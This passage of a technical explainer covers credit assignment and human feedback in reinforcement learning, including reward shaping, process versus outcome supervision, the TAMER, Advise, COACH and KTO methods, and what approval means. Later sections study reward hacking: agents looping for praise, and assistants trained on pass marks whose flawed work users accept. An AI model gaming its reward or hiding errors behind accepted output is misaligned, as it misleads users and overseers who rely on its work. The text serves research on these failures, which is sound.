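Here *s*′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the extra rewards along a run add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, because the intermediate values of Φ cancel. If Φ is zero whenever an episode ends, this total is the same for every run from a given start, so the extra rewards can't change which policy is best.

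On the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Riding from 100 metres away to 90 would gain 10 and riding back would lose 10, so a full circle would gain nothing. In the office task, a developer could set Φ to 0.1 for a booked room. An assistant that repeatedly booked and cancelled the same room would gain 0.1 with each booking and lose it with each cancellation, whereas a plain bonus of 0.1 per booking would add up.

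Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any extra reward that depends on the situation and the action but doesn't have this form makes a wrong policy optimal in at least one task. A developer who knows the task well may still be able to use such a reward safely.

The theorem covers only which policy is best, so a misleading potential can still slow learning. Shaping also preserves the flaws of the original verdict. If users regularly fail to notice that a budget figure is last year's, the best policy under the shaped reward is still one whose work users accept, whether or not the figure is right.

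A good choice of potential is the probability of success from the current situation. The extra reward for a step is then the change in that probability, which is what a perfect critic would assign. Developers can estimate this probability by restarting a run many times from the same point and measuring the fraction that succeed. Restarting eight times after each of forty steps takes 320 partial runs for one episode, so the method is practical only if an automatic check or a reward model judges the results. It also requires that the run can be restarted from the same point, which is impossible after an irreversible action such as sending invitations.

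How a developer turns these estimates into rewards matters. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that a policy's advantage, the gain from an action over that policy's average, can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. Developers often use the Q-function, the expected final reward after each action, as the step reward instead, but this can fail.

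Suppose an agent starts with a 50% chance of success. Route A raises it to 90% and keeps it there. Route B lowers it to 20%, because the policy used for the estimates usually gets the next step wrong, and then a good move raises it to 100%. Adding up the Q-values gives 1.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so the agent would choose the worse route. Adding up the changes gives 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, which ranks the routes correctly.

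### Relabelling failures

A run that fails at its assigned goal may still show the agent how to reach a different one. If the user asks for a meeting on Tuesday and the assistant arranges one on Thursday, the run fails the request but is a good example of how to arrange a Thursday meeting. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) turned this idea into a training method. The agent takes its goal as an input. After each episode, the software stores the run with its original goal and again with a goal the agent reached, recalculating the reward for each.

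One of their tests resembles the problem with ten choices. The agent had to turn a row of *n* bits into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time, with no reward for getting close. The algorithm learned to do this for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Random exploration could never have reached a given 50-bit pattern in a realistic time, but every episode reached some pattern, and what the agent learned about reaching one helped it reach others.

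Relabelling a failed run with a different goal requires a rule that can judge any run against any goal. Such a rule is simple when the goal is a pattern of bits or a position for a robot arm. Human approval is harder to recalculate, because the user who rejected the Thursday meeting never said whether someone who wanted a Thursday meeting would have liked the agenda. Some failures also have no useful goal to relabel them with, such as a budget meeting with last year's figures, which no user would request.

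### When one verdict per episode is enough

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study an agent that gets only a yes or no at the end of each episode. They assume that it can summarise any run τ by a known list of features φ(τ), and that the probability of a yes is

1 / (1 + e^−*w*·φ(τ)),

where the weights *w* are unknown. This is the same curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses for preferences. The agent estimates the weights from past verdicts, adds a bonus for features and actions it has rarely tried, and picks the policy that looks best with the bonus included.

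The agent's regret provably grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Its average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves the bound on that average. This shows that an agent can learn from rare yes-or-no verdicts, even over many steps.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the agent knows in advance which features matter and that the numbers of possible situations and actions are finite. The bound can also grow exponentially with the size of the weights, and the weights are large when some runs get almost certain verdicts. The algorithm may be impractical to run, since finding the policy that looks best can be hard. Chatterji and colleagues have a version that runs efficiently, but it learns more slowly and requires features that add up across steps and a guarantee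 that the agent can explore all of them.

Jia and colleagues compare outcome supervision, which gives one total reward for a run, with process supervision, which gives a reward for each step. They consider an agent that learns from a fixed archive and assume that the total is the sum of the step rewards. Their method fits a model of step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then uses it to fill in the missing rewards. With *n* runs of *H* steps, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of the order of

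*H*^(3/2) · √(*C* log(*M*/δ) / *n*).

*M* is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the archive contains that action in that situation.

Coverage makes it unlikely that the fitted model matches every total while being wrong about two steps in opposite directions. If it credits the room with 0.2 too much and the agenda with 0.2 too little, the errors cancel in runs with both. But when many runs pass through the same situation, the archive also contains runs with that room and other agendas, and the model's totals don't match in those runs.

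Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Those factors can still be large. With the same coverage, the bound on the number of runs is 64 times as large for forty steps as for ten.

The result is also weakest for language models, the case that prompted much of the debate. In their discussion of DPO, Jia and colleagues note that when each action is a token, the situation includes all the text so far. Two answers that differ in one early word never reach the same situation again, so the archive has to cover whole answers, not just individual steps. The office assistant would fare better if its situation were only the current state of the calendar and bookings, because many different runs could reach the same state.

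An agent that gathers its own data has to find good runs before it can learn from them. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case. The number of episodes it needs is proportional to *H*³ and to coverability, which measures how many different situations and actions the available policies can lead to. The algorithm also needs function classes that can represent the true rewards and values, as well as the earlier values it computes from later ones. If actions have fully predictable results, the algorithm is simpler and does not need this last condition. The guarantee extends to preferences between pairs of runs.

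If the situation records every earlier choice, coverability in the ten-choice problem is 1,024, so the theory offers no shortcut. Chen and colleagues also warn against fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it, because an error in the model can keep the agent away from the runs that would reveal the error. In the worst case, the agent never finds a good policy.

Even a task with only two steps can be far harder to learn from outcomes than from step rewards, because adding two rewards together can hide information that each would have shown separately. In one constructed example, the number of episodes needed grows at most with the square of *d*, the number of unknown reward parameters, when the agent sees a reward for each step, but exponentially with *d* when it sees only the total. Doubling *d* multiplies the upper bound for step rewards by four but squares the lower bound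 for outcomes.

### Step-by-step supervision in practice

The early experiments made process supervision look clearly better for some purposes. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong final answers on school maths problems. But with step feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, fewer correct answers were reached through faulty steps. The best results cut the share of such answers to 3.4%, from 14.0% in earlier work.

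Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps and used them to train a verifier, a model that judges solutions. The verifier then picked one of many solutions that another model had written for each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained on final answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a study of improvements made after the main training, puts the relative gain at about 8%.

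That experiment didn't use the step labels to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it doesn't show that process supervision makes a better policy. The two kinds of labels also differed in source, not just frequency. People judged the steps, while a program checked the final answers and passed any solution that reached the right answer, even by bad reasoning.

Jia and colleagues argue that any remaining gap between supervising outcomes and supervising steps probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in outcomes. They point to models that learn well from outcomes alone, such as DeepSeek-R1, and to methods that derive step rewards automatically from final results. These practical successes support their view better than their theorem does, because the theorem relies on a coverage condition that is hard for language models to meet.

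Outcome rewards seem to leave wasted steps in place. *Learning to Think* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) divided the reasoning of two small models into up to 30 segments, stopping after each one to ask for an answer. On 4,428 competition maths problems, accuracy peaked after about 16 to 20 segments and then fell. On average, the models used more than twice as many tokens as they needed. We would expect this if padding in a correct answer gets the same credit as the decisive step. But one model had learned by imitating a larger model's answers, so the evidence about outcome rewards is partly indirect.

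Wang and colleagues address this by automatically rewarding each segment. They report over 10% higher accuracy and twice the token efficiency compared with training on outcomes alone. They measured these gains in their own tests, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A simple penalty for length might also remove some of the waste.

Pang and Wang found a different weakness in outcome training, which can reinforce a good strategy too weakly for the model to keep using it on unfamiliar problems. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a function's code and an output, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output. The model could work backwards through the code, which was the better strategy, or try inputs one after another. After outcome training, it worked backwards in 85% of its answers to problems like those in training and got about 90% right. On three of the four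 harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time, and on the hardest set its accuracy fell to 6%.

The researchers restored the strategy without labelling any steps, by mixing in an equal number of problems with exactly one solution, where guessing is less likely to succeed. This nearly doubled how often the model worked backwards on the harder sets and raised its accuracy there. With three times as many single-solution problems as ordinary ones, the model worked backwards even more often but was less accurate, because it made more errors in carrying out the method. A developer can therefore improve credit assignment by choosing tasks in which good and bad strategies lead to different verdicts, but may still have to train the skills that the good strategy needs.

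*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that earlier work had no complete theory of when process supervision helps, and aims to provide one for training a verifier on a fixed number of examples. Its running example is a legal compliance assistant that reasons in twelve steps, so each case needs twelve labels under process supervision and one under outcome supervision. If every label cost the same, a company could buy step labels for 1,000 cases or verdicts on 12,000. For the forty-step office task, the choice would be between step labels for 1,000 jobs and verdicts on 40,000. A user who spends one minute on each finished job is also unlikely to label forty steps.

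## What a human trainer means by approval

Credit assignment can identify the decision that earned an approval, but the agent must also interpret what the person meant by it. Suppose the user watches the office assistant work and presses accept when it writes a one-line agenda for the budget meeting. They may mean that the preparations are going well, that one line is an improvement because the assistant usually writes no agenda, or that it should always write one-line agendas. Every training algorithm relies on an assumption about what approval means, and if that assumption is wrong, more feedback can make the agent worse.

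### Reward, advantage and instruction

An approval is a reward if the agent should count it towards a total. With each verdict written as a number *r*, the agent tries to maximise

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

and it will accept a rejection now in exchange for enough approval later.

An approval expresses an advantage if it compares the action with what the agent would usually do. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, use the standard definition,

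*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

*Q* is the expected reward after taking action *a* in situation *s* under the current policy, and *V* is the average of *Q* over the actions the policy would choose there. When the policy changes, *V* changes too, so a trainer can approve an action one month and reject it the next.

An approval is an instruction if it labels the action as right for that situation. The agent then has no total of approvals to maximise, and its earlier actions don't matter.

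Suppose the user accepts 20% of finished jobs with no agenda, 50% of those with a one-line agenda and 90% of those with a full agenda.

| Agenda | Chance of acceptance | Advantage if it usually sends none | Advantage if it usually sends a full one | Right action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | −0.7 | No |
| One line | 50% | +0.3 | −0.4 | No |
| Full | 90% | +0.7 | 0 | Yes |

A user who judges each action against the assistant's usual behaviour will approve a one-line agenda when the assistant normally sends none, and reject it once full agendas are normal. If the user approves it five times in the first period and rejects it twice in the second, an algorithm that treats verdicts as instructions will find a clear majority in favour of one-line agendas. Full agendas have the opposite problem, because the user stops praising them once the assistant always sends them and they are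 no longer better than usual. For a reward-maximising agent, this is a drop in reward.

Reading a reward as an instruction causes a different error. If the assistant interrupts to ask which budget figures to use, the user might give −0.2 for the interruption and +1 for the better papers that result. As rewards, these add up to +0.8, so asking is worthwhile. An algorithm that treats the −0.2 as an instruction learns never to ask.

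### Loops for more praise

An agent that treats praise as reward can learn to repeat praised steps without finishing the task, like the simulated bicycle that rode in circles. If a trainer gives a virtual dog a reward of 1 for each step towards a door and −0.5 for each step away, a dog that maximises its total undiscounted reward will pace back and forth and never go in.

Under Ng and colleagues' shaping rule, a step back would lose as much reward as a step forward gained, but people don't balance their feedback this way. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, cite earlier evidence that people give more praise than criticism and stop praising once the agent seems to have learned.

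In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) examined what people expect a learner to do with praise. In a virtual animal-training task, people judged isolated actions in one experiment and taught a learner over time in another. The results favoured a model in which teachers expect the learner to take feedback as a comment on its action over one in which they expect it to maximise reward. MacGlashan and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that software that treats human feedback as reward often falls into "positive reward cycles". These cycles appear only when an algorithm adds up feedback that makes sense as a series of comments.

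People who receive feedback seem to interpret it in a similar way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one. A standard reward-maximising agent would ignore a punishment that did not reduce its reward.

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues trained agents with feedback from a simulated teacher. When the feedback was rare or sometimes wrong, agents that added it to their reward could repeat the same moves for ever. In the road-crossing game Frogger, this happened whenever an approval was worth more than 1 point, so the researchers kept it at 1, compared with 500 for reaching the other side. In Pac-Man, the character stepped back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost approached.

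### Approval as a label on the action

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoided these loops by having the agent predict each verdict instead of adding verdicts up. In their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches the agent and presses one key for good and another for bad. The agent learns a function *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) that predicts the verdict on each action. After a verdict *h*, it moves its prediction part of the way towards *h*, and it always takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores future verdicts on the assumption that the trainer has already considered where the action leads. A step away from the door therefore gets a low prediction, however much praise the next step would earn.

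Credit assignment is also much easier when the person responds within moments. In the game Mountain Car, where the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone allowed for reaction time by spreading each verdict over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. The office user's click comes at the end of forty steps, so its timing doesn't narrow down which steps led to it.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. After each trainer had done two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines on average in the third game, when the automatic methods in the comparison had cleared five at most. But after 3,000 games, the best automatic method cleared over 586,000 lines per game. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Human feedback can improve an agent quickly,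 but the improvement may stop when the trainer can no longer see what the agent is doing wrong.

TAMER's predictions don't show how far to trust each verdict. Griffith and colleagues dealt with this in an algorithm called Advise, which treats each verdict as evidence about whether an action is right. Let *C* be the probability that the trainer's verdict is correct, and Δ the number of approvals of an action minus the number of rejections. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is

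P(right) = *C*^Δ / (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ).

If a trainer is right 80% of the time and has approved an action three more times than they have rejected it, the probability that the action is right is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98.5%. Each approval multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each rejection divides them by 4, so three extra approvals give odds of 64 to 1. Ten approvals and seven rejections give the same probability as three approvals and no rejections.

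Griffith and colleagues also give a version for situations with exactly one right action. If there are four possible actions and the trainer has given verdicts on only one, the same three extra approvals make that action about 95.5% likely to be right. Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the agent's own estimates from experience, so experience can outweigh a few doubtful verdicts.

The formula is sensitive to its assumptions. If the trainer is right only 60% of the time, three extra approvals justify 77% confidence, not 98.5%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. A user who never checks the budget figure might approve last year's figure ten times. With *C* set at 0.8, Advise would calculate odds of over a million to one in favour of the wrong figure.

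In tests with a simulated teacher, Advise did well when feedback was frequent and correct. On a scale where 0 means no better than an agent without feedback, it scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Adding feedback to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher judged only one action in ten, Advise scored about zero in both games, while adding feedback to the reward scored −0.47 in Pac-Man. The tests favoured Advise somewhat, because the simulated teacher made exactly the independent errors that the formula assumes.

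Cederborg and colleagues then tried the algorithm with 26 people, who judged moves in recorded Pac-Man games. The learning agents averaged 462 points on one board with human feedback, 444 with a simulated teacher's feedback and 426 with none. On a harder board the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The simulated teacher used one winning strategy and labelled a move "right" only if it was optimal under that strategy, so it rejected moves from other winning strategies. People labelled any acceptable move "right", and the agents learned more from this looser standard.

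*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to several trainers whose reliability the agent doesn't know. The agent estimates each trainer's *C* from the feedback as it arrives, and asks about the actions it is least certain of. If a trainer who is right 90% of the time approves an action and one who is right 60% of the time rejects it, the odds are 9 ÷ 1.5, or 6 to 1, in favour of the action. A trainer who is usually wrong is also useful once the agent knows this. The agents learned faster in most tasks, which included controlling blood sugar in a diabetes simulator, but the feedback was simulated and Erskine and colleagues call the results preliminary.

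### Approval relative to usual behaviour

TAMER and Advise assume that a trainer's verdict doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by hiring people online to train a virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50, with scolding and a mild electric shock marked on one side and praise and treats on the other.

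A script controlled the dog. In the first two rounds, the dog walked through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the trainer's group. In the third round, the dog took the detour for every trainer, and the researchers compared how the groups judged its first step.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean verdict on the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
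| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had improved praised the same step that the other two groups criticized. Individual verdicts varied widely, and only the group whose dog had improved differed reliably from the other two.

The advantage only partly explains these results. A dog that has taken the detour twice and takes it again is doing what it usually does, so its advantage should be zero, yet its trainers gave it −18.3. They seem to have also compared the detour with the best route. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour against the trainer's desired policy. That standard would give the best action 0 and any worse action a negative score, which would explain the −18.3 but not the praise in the first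 group. People probably compare an action with both the learner's usual behaviour and the behaviour they want.

MacGlashan and colleagues built the advantage reading into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After a verdict *f* on an action, it changes the policy's parameters by

α · *f* · ∇log π(*a*|*s*),

where α is the size of the step. This is the ordinary policy-gradient update with the person's verdict in place of a calculated advantage. If the verdicts equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. The trainer can't see the policy, though, and has to estimate it by watching.

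The researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of them taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each by pressing buttons worth +1, +4 or −1. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several skills. This is more a demonstration of COACH than a fair comparison, since the trainer knew how COACH worked and used techniques that suited it.

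A constructed case shows why TAMER failed. The robot first received many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, and then learned to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying, so the small reward lowered that prediction. For example, if it predicts 10 for staying and 5 for moving, a reward of 1 lowers the prediction for staying and can eventually bring it below 5. COACH, by contrast, strengthens an action after any positive feedback.

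That feature also means COACH can learn the wrong thing from encouragement. Cederborg and colleagues note that human teachers use evaluation buttons to motivate a learner or to comment on what they expect it to do next. If the user presses accept to encourage the assistant after a clumsy attempt, COACH makes that attempt more likely. In earlier research they cite, giving teachers a separate button for encouragement reduced this habit and improved learning.

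A person can also leave less to interpretation by saying how the agent should change. Schiavi and colleagues tested this in billiards and robot-navigation tasks, where a trainer could give a direction for improvement, such as "more to the left". In billiards, the agent needed about a fifth as many of these comments as numerical scores to speed up learning by the same amount. In navigation, it needed almost a tenth as many. Software generated the labels for these comparisons, so the results do not account for the mistakes that people make about direction.

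### What silence means

TAMER, Advise and COACH all leave their estimates or policies unchanged when the trainer does nothing. Knox and Stone chose this because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied. But silence can be evidence if the agent has a model of the trainer's habits.

If a trainer rejects 90% of poor actions but praises only 20% of good ones, they stay silent after 10% of poor actions and 80% of good ones. When good and poor actions are equally common, an action this trainer ignores is 89% likely to be good. If a trainer instead praises 90% of good actions and rejects only 20% of poor ones, an ignored action is 89% likely to be poor. Silence carries no information if the trainer ignores good and poor actions equally often.

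Loftin and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called SABL. As MacGlashan and colleagues describe it, the model has parameters for how often a trainer gives explicit praise or criticism, and it can learn them during training. Silence can then be evidence for an action with one trainer and against it with another.

Cederborg and colleagues found that their 26 teachers were silent after 30% of moves on average. Counting silence as approval produced better Pac-Man agents than counting it as rejection, even when the teachers had just heard that the agent would take silence to mean it could have done better. The experiment can't show how much of this advantage came from what the teachers meant by silence and how much came from the recorded moves, which were better than random ones. Even with no teacher involved, an agent that counted every recorded move as good did better than one that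 counted every move as bad.

Telling teachers what their silence would mean evidently doesn't ensure that they use it well. When the researchers told them it would mean "no mistake", the learning agents' average score fell from 462 to 447 points on one board and from 413 to 371 on the other. Telling them it would mean "could have done better" made little difference.

Feedback that fades is harder to interpret than feedback that is missing. MacGlashan and colleagues list gradually decreasing praise among the techniques of animal trainers. The advantage of a better action also decreases, reaching zero as the agent adopts that action. But an algorithm that treats silence as a reward of 0 would treat a newly mastered action as one that no longer earns reward.

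### From a few verdicts to many behaviours

No user can comment on every action of an agent that makes millions of choices, so training has to generalise from a few verdicts to behaviour that nobody judged. A reward model does this by learning from comparisons. Each comparison changes the model's parameters to raise the preferred run's score and lower the other's, in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.5 if the two scores were equal, 0.12 if the preferred run's score was already two points higher, and 0.88 if it was two points lower.

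A reward model uses the same parameters to score every run, so one comparison also changes the scores of runs that nobody has seen. If users keep preferring meetings with a full agenda, the model will give higher scores to other runs with full agendas, and to runs that share any other feature the preferred ones had in common. An agent optimised too hard against this model learns behaviour that the model scores highly by mistake.

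Christiano and colleagues established the method for modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, judging less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers used about 700 comparisons for each of a set of simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each Atari game. They also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no programmed reward, using about 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

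A comparison also partly settles what approval means, because the person sees what the agent's behaviour is being measured against. The dog trainers had to supply their own standard, and different histories led them to different standards. A drawback of comparisons is that only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the model can learn that one agenda is better than another without learning whether either is acceptable.

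It can still be unclear which quality the person was judging. In an example from Torne and colleagues, one robot run is faster and another is safer. They let people name qualities such as speed or carefulness and choose the better run on each. Across four real and two simulated tasks, robots trained this way did 38 percentage points better than those trained on success alone or on a single overall preference. People gave more answers per pair, so part of the gain may come from the extra information.

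Most users will never see two versions of the same budget meeting, but KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, can learn from their single verdicts. Let *r* be log(π/π₀), where π is the answer's current probability and π₀ its probability before this training began. Let *z* be the average of *r* over the model's own answers. Leaving aside weights, training tries to increase

σ(β(*r* − *z*)) for an approved answer, and σ(β(*z* − *r*)) for a rejected one,

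where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) and β controls how quickly the curve levels off. An approval therefore raises an answer's probability relative to how far the model has already drifted in general. A developer can weight the two kinds of verdict differently, for example by counting each rejection nine times if users approve nine answers in ten.

A verdict that strongly contradicts what the model has learned has little effect in KTO but a large effect in comparison training. KTO's update is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when the sigmoid's input is 0 and about 0.018 when it is 4 or −4, so such a verdict produces about a fourteenth of the maximum update. A reward model trained on comparisons changes most after a result to which it had assigned a low probability. KTO's small updates protect it from careless clicks, but they also make a firmly learned mistake hard to correct.

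With either method, approval still depends on the assistant's past behaviour. If the company pools clicks from a year in which the office assistant steadily improved, the data will include approvals of one-line agendas from the first months and rejections of the same agendas from the last months. KTO treats both as judgements of the answer itself, so the model learns whichever judgement is more common.

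### Reactions that people don't intend as feedback

Some recent systems drop the button and infer approval from how a person reacts. These reactions are plentiful, but what they mean is even less certain because the person isn't trying to teach anything. A person may reply just as happily to flattery as to good work. *Learning through Discernment* sets unclear reactions aside, whereas RLinf's guide counts even silence as a rejection.

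Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used electrical activity recorded from the scalp as feedback. This activity shows a characteristic response when people see a robot make an error. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability *p* of this response, and gave a simulated robot arm a reward of 1 − *p*, combined with rewards and penalties for events such as success and collisions. The arm had to pick up a can and place it elsewhere without hitting any of four obstacles.

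Late in training, arms that learned with brain signals succeeded in 39% of test episodes. Arms rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions never succeeded, while those given a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 54%. The classifier was right 70% to 90% of the time for most of the 12 people, and Kim and colleagues report that the signal helped even where it was less accurate. They describe the results as comparable to those from the hand-written reward. That is generous given the 15-point gap, although success rates varied widely between runs.

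The experiment replayed recordings of people watching a different robot, so it shows that an agent can learn from a signal this noisy, but not how people would respond to this agent as it changed. If an error response depends on what the viewer expected, as the dog trainers' verdicts partly did, viewers might stop producing one once they got used to a clumsy arm. The reward 1 − *p* also can't fall below zero, so if it were the only reward, an arm would earn some for every uneventful moment and could increase its total by never putting down the can.

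## What a coarse verdict leaves unspecified

An agent can interpret an approval exactly as the user meant it and still have many ways to get the next one. Suppose an assistant writes budget papers, and users accept any with correct figures, whether the agenda is full or only one line long. Their verdicts separate accepted runs from rejected ones but don't rank the accepted ones. The users may prefer full agendas, but their verdicts don't show it, so other factors determine which kind the assistant ends up writing.

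### What decides among accepted behaviours

Suppose the untrained assistant writes a one-line agenda with correct figures 30% of the time, writes a full agenda with correct figures 10% of the time, and makes errors the other 60%. If the human accepts every agenda with correct figures, rejection fine-tuning imitates only those runs. On average it keeps their 3 to 1 ratio, so the assistant ends up writing 75% one-line agendas and 25% full ones.

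Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀ also keeps this ratio. With the usual penalty, the best policy gives each run τ a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) · e^(*R*(τ)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Two runs with the same reward have the same second factor, so their relative probabilities stay where they started.

Without the penalty, training can widen the gap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model in which the score behind each output rises at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. Both kinds of agenda have the same advantage, but the score for one-line agendas rises three times as fast at first because they are three times as common. In this model, by the time users accept 99% of the assistant's work, it writes one-line agendas about 95% of the time and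 full ones about 4%. The ratio has grown from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1, although no user preferred short agendas. Real training also works from random samples, so a few lucky early runs could give one of two equally common habits a lead, which training could then widen in the same way.

The design of the learning system matters too. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of turning a language model into a reward model. An explicit reward model computes a score from the language model's internal representation of an answer. An implicit one, the kind that DPO trains, uses the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability before training. The researchers trained both kinds on the same comparisons, starting from the same six language models.

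The implicit models usually did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test answers, though they did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to a reliance on particular words. Raising an implicit model's score for one answer can leave its score for a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. The same approvals of a full agenda could therefore teach one model to score agendas on their content and another to score them on their phrasing.

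### Preferences that feedback cannot distinguish

Collecting more verdicts doesn't always settle what the principal wants. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what remains unknown even with unlimited data. They treat a type of feedback as a function *f* that turns a reward function *R* into observations. If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), no amount of that feedback can tell the two reward functions apart. The ambiguity is harmless for computing some result *g*, such as the best policy, as long as

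*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

Any ambiguity in the feedback remains in whatever a developer computes from it. A larger reward model can't recover a distinction that the feedback doesn't contain, although it may predict that distinction correctly using other information.

Even the exact total reward of every episode doesn't fully determine the reward function. It doesn't fix the rewards of situations the agent can't reach, and it allows the kind of potential-based shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. A verdict that shows only whether the total met a pass mark determines much less. If the pass mark is 1, a job worth 2 and a job worth 50 both pass.

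An inconsistent judge can reveal more than a consistent one. A rater who always picks the better of two runs reveals only their order. If the rater errs less often when the difference is larger, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of each choice also reveals the size of the difference. The same applies to accept-or-reject verdicts under the curve that Chatterji and colleagues assume. Acceptance rates of 90% and 99% correspond to scores of about 2.2 and 4.6, but a perfectly consistent user might accept both kinds of job every time. Estimating these differences requires many verdicts on the same behaviour and errors that follow the assumed curve. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly for real people.

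When results are uncertain, knowing the order of a user's preferences is not enough to choose the best action. Suppose a user prefers a full agenda to one line, and one line to nothing. That ranking doesn't determine whether the assistant should write one line, which it is certain to finish, or attempt a full agenda with a 50% chance of running out of time and sending nothing.

The ambiguity can become severe when the agent moves to a new environment. An approval that expresses an advantage depends only on expected rewards, so it can't show how the reward for an action varies with the result. Suppose the booking system confirms 90% of room requests and puts 10% on a waiting list. A reward of 1 for a confirmation and 0 for a place on the list averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for a confirmation and 9 for a place on the list. In a building where half of all requests go on the list, the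 averages become 0.5 and 4.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for feedback of this type, the learned reward can take any value for actions whose chances of each result have changed. A user who judges each result after seeing it would tell these two reward functions apart.

### When a proxy can be hacked

A proxy is a reward that stands in for what the principal wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would improve it while making the true result worse. With *J* for a policy's average true reward and *J*ₚ for its average proxy reward, this means there are two policies π and π′ with

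*J*ₚ(π) < *J*ₚ(π′) and *J*(π) > *J*(π′).

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot just chooses a set of rooms, because no set scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

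A pass mark can be hackable even if it never ranks a worse job above a better one. Suppose excellent budget papers are worth 1, adequate ones 0.5 and wrong ones 0, and the user accepts the first two. An assistant that always produces adequate papers passes every time, with an average value of 0.5. Another produces excellent papers 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, so it passes only 90% of the time but has an average value of 0.9. Training on the verdicts favours the first assistant. An officeholder who aims only to meet voters' minimum standard may face a similar incentive, though this analogy is not from the paper.

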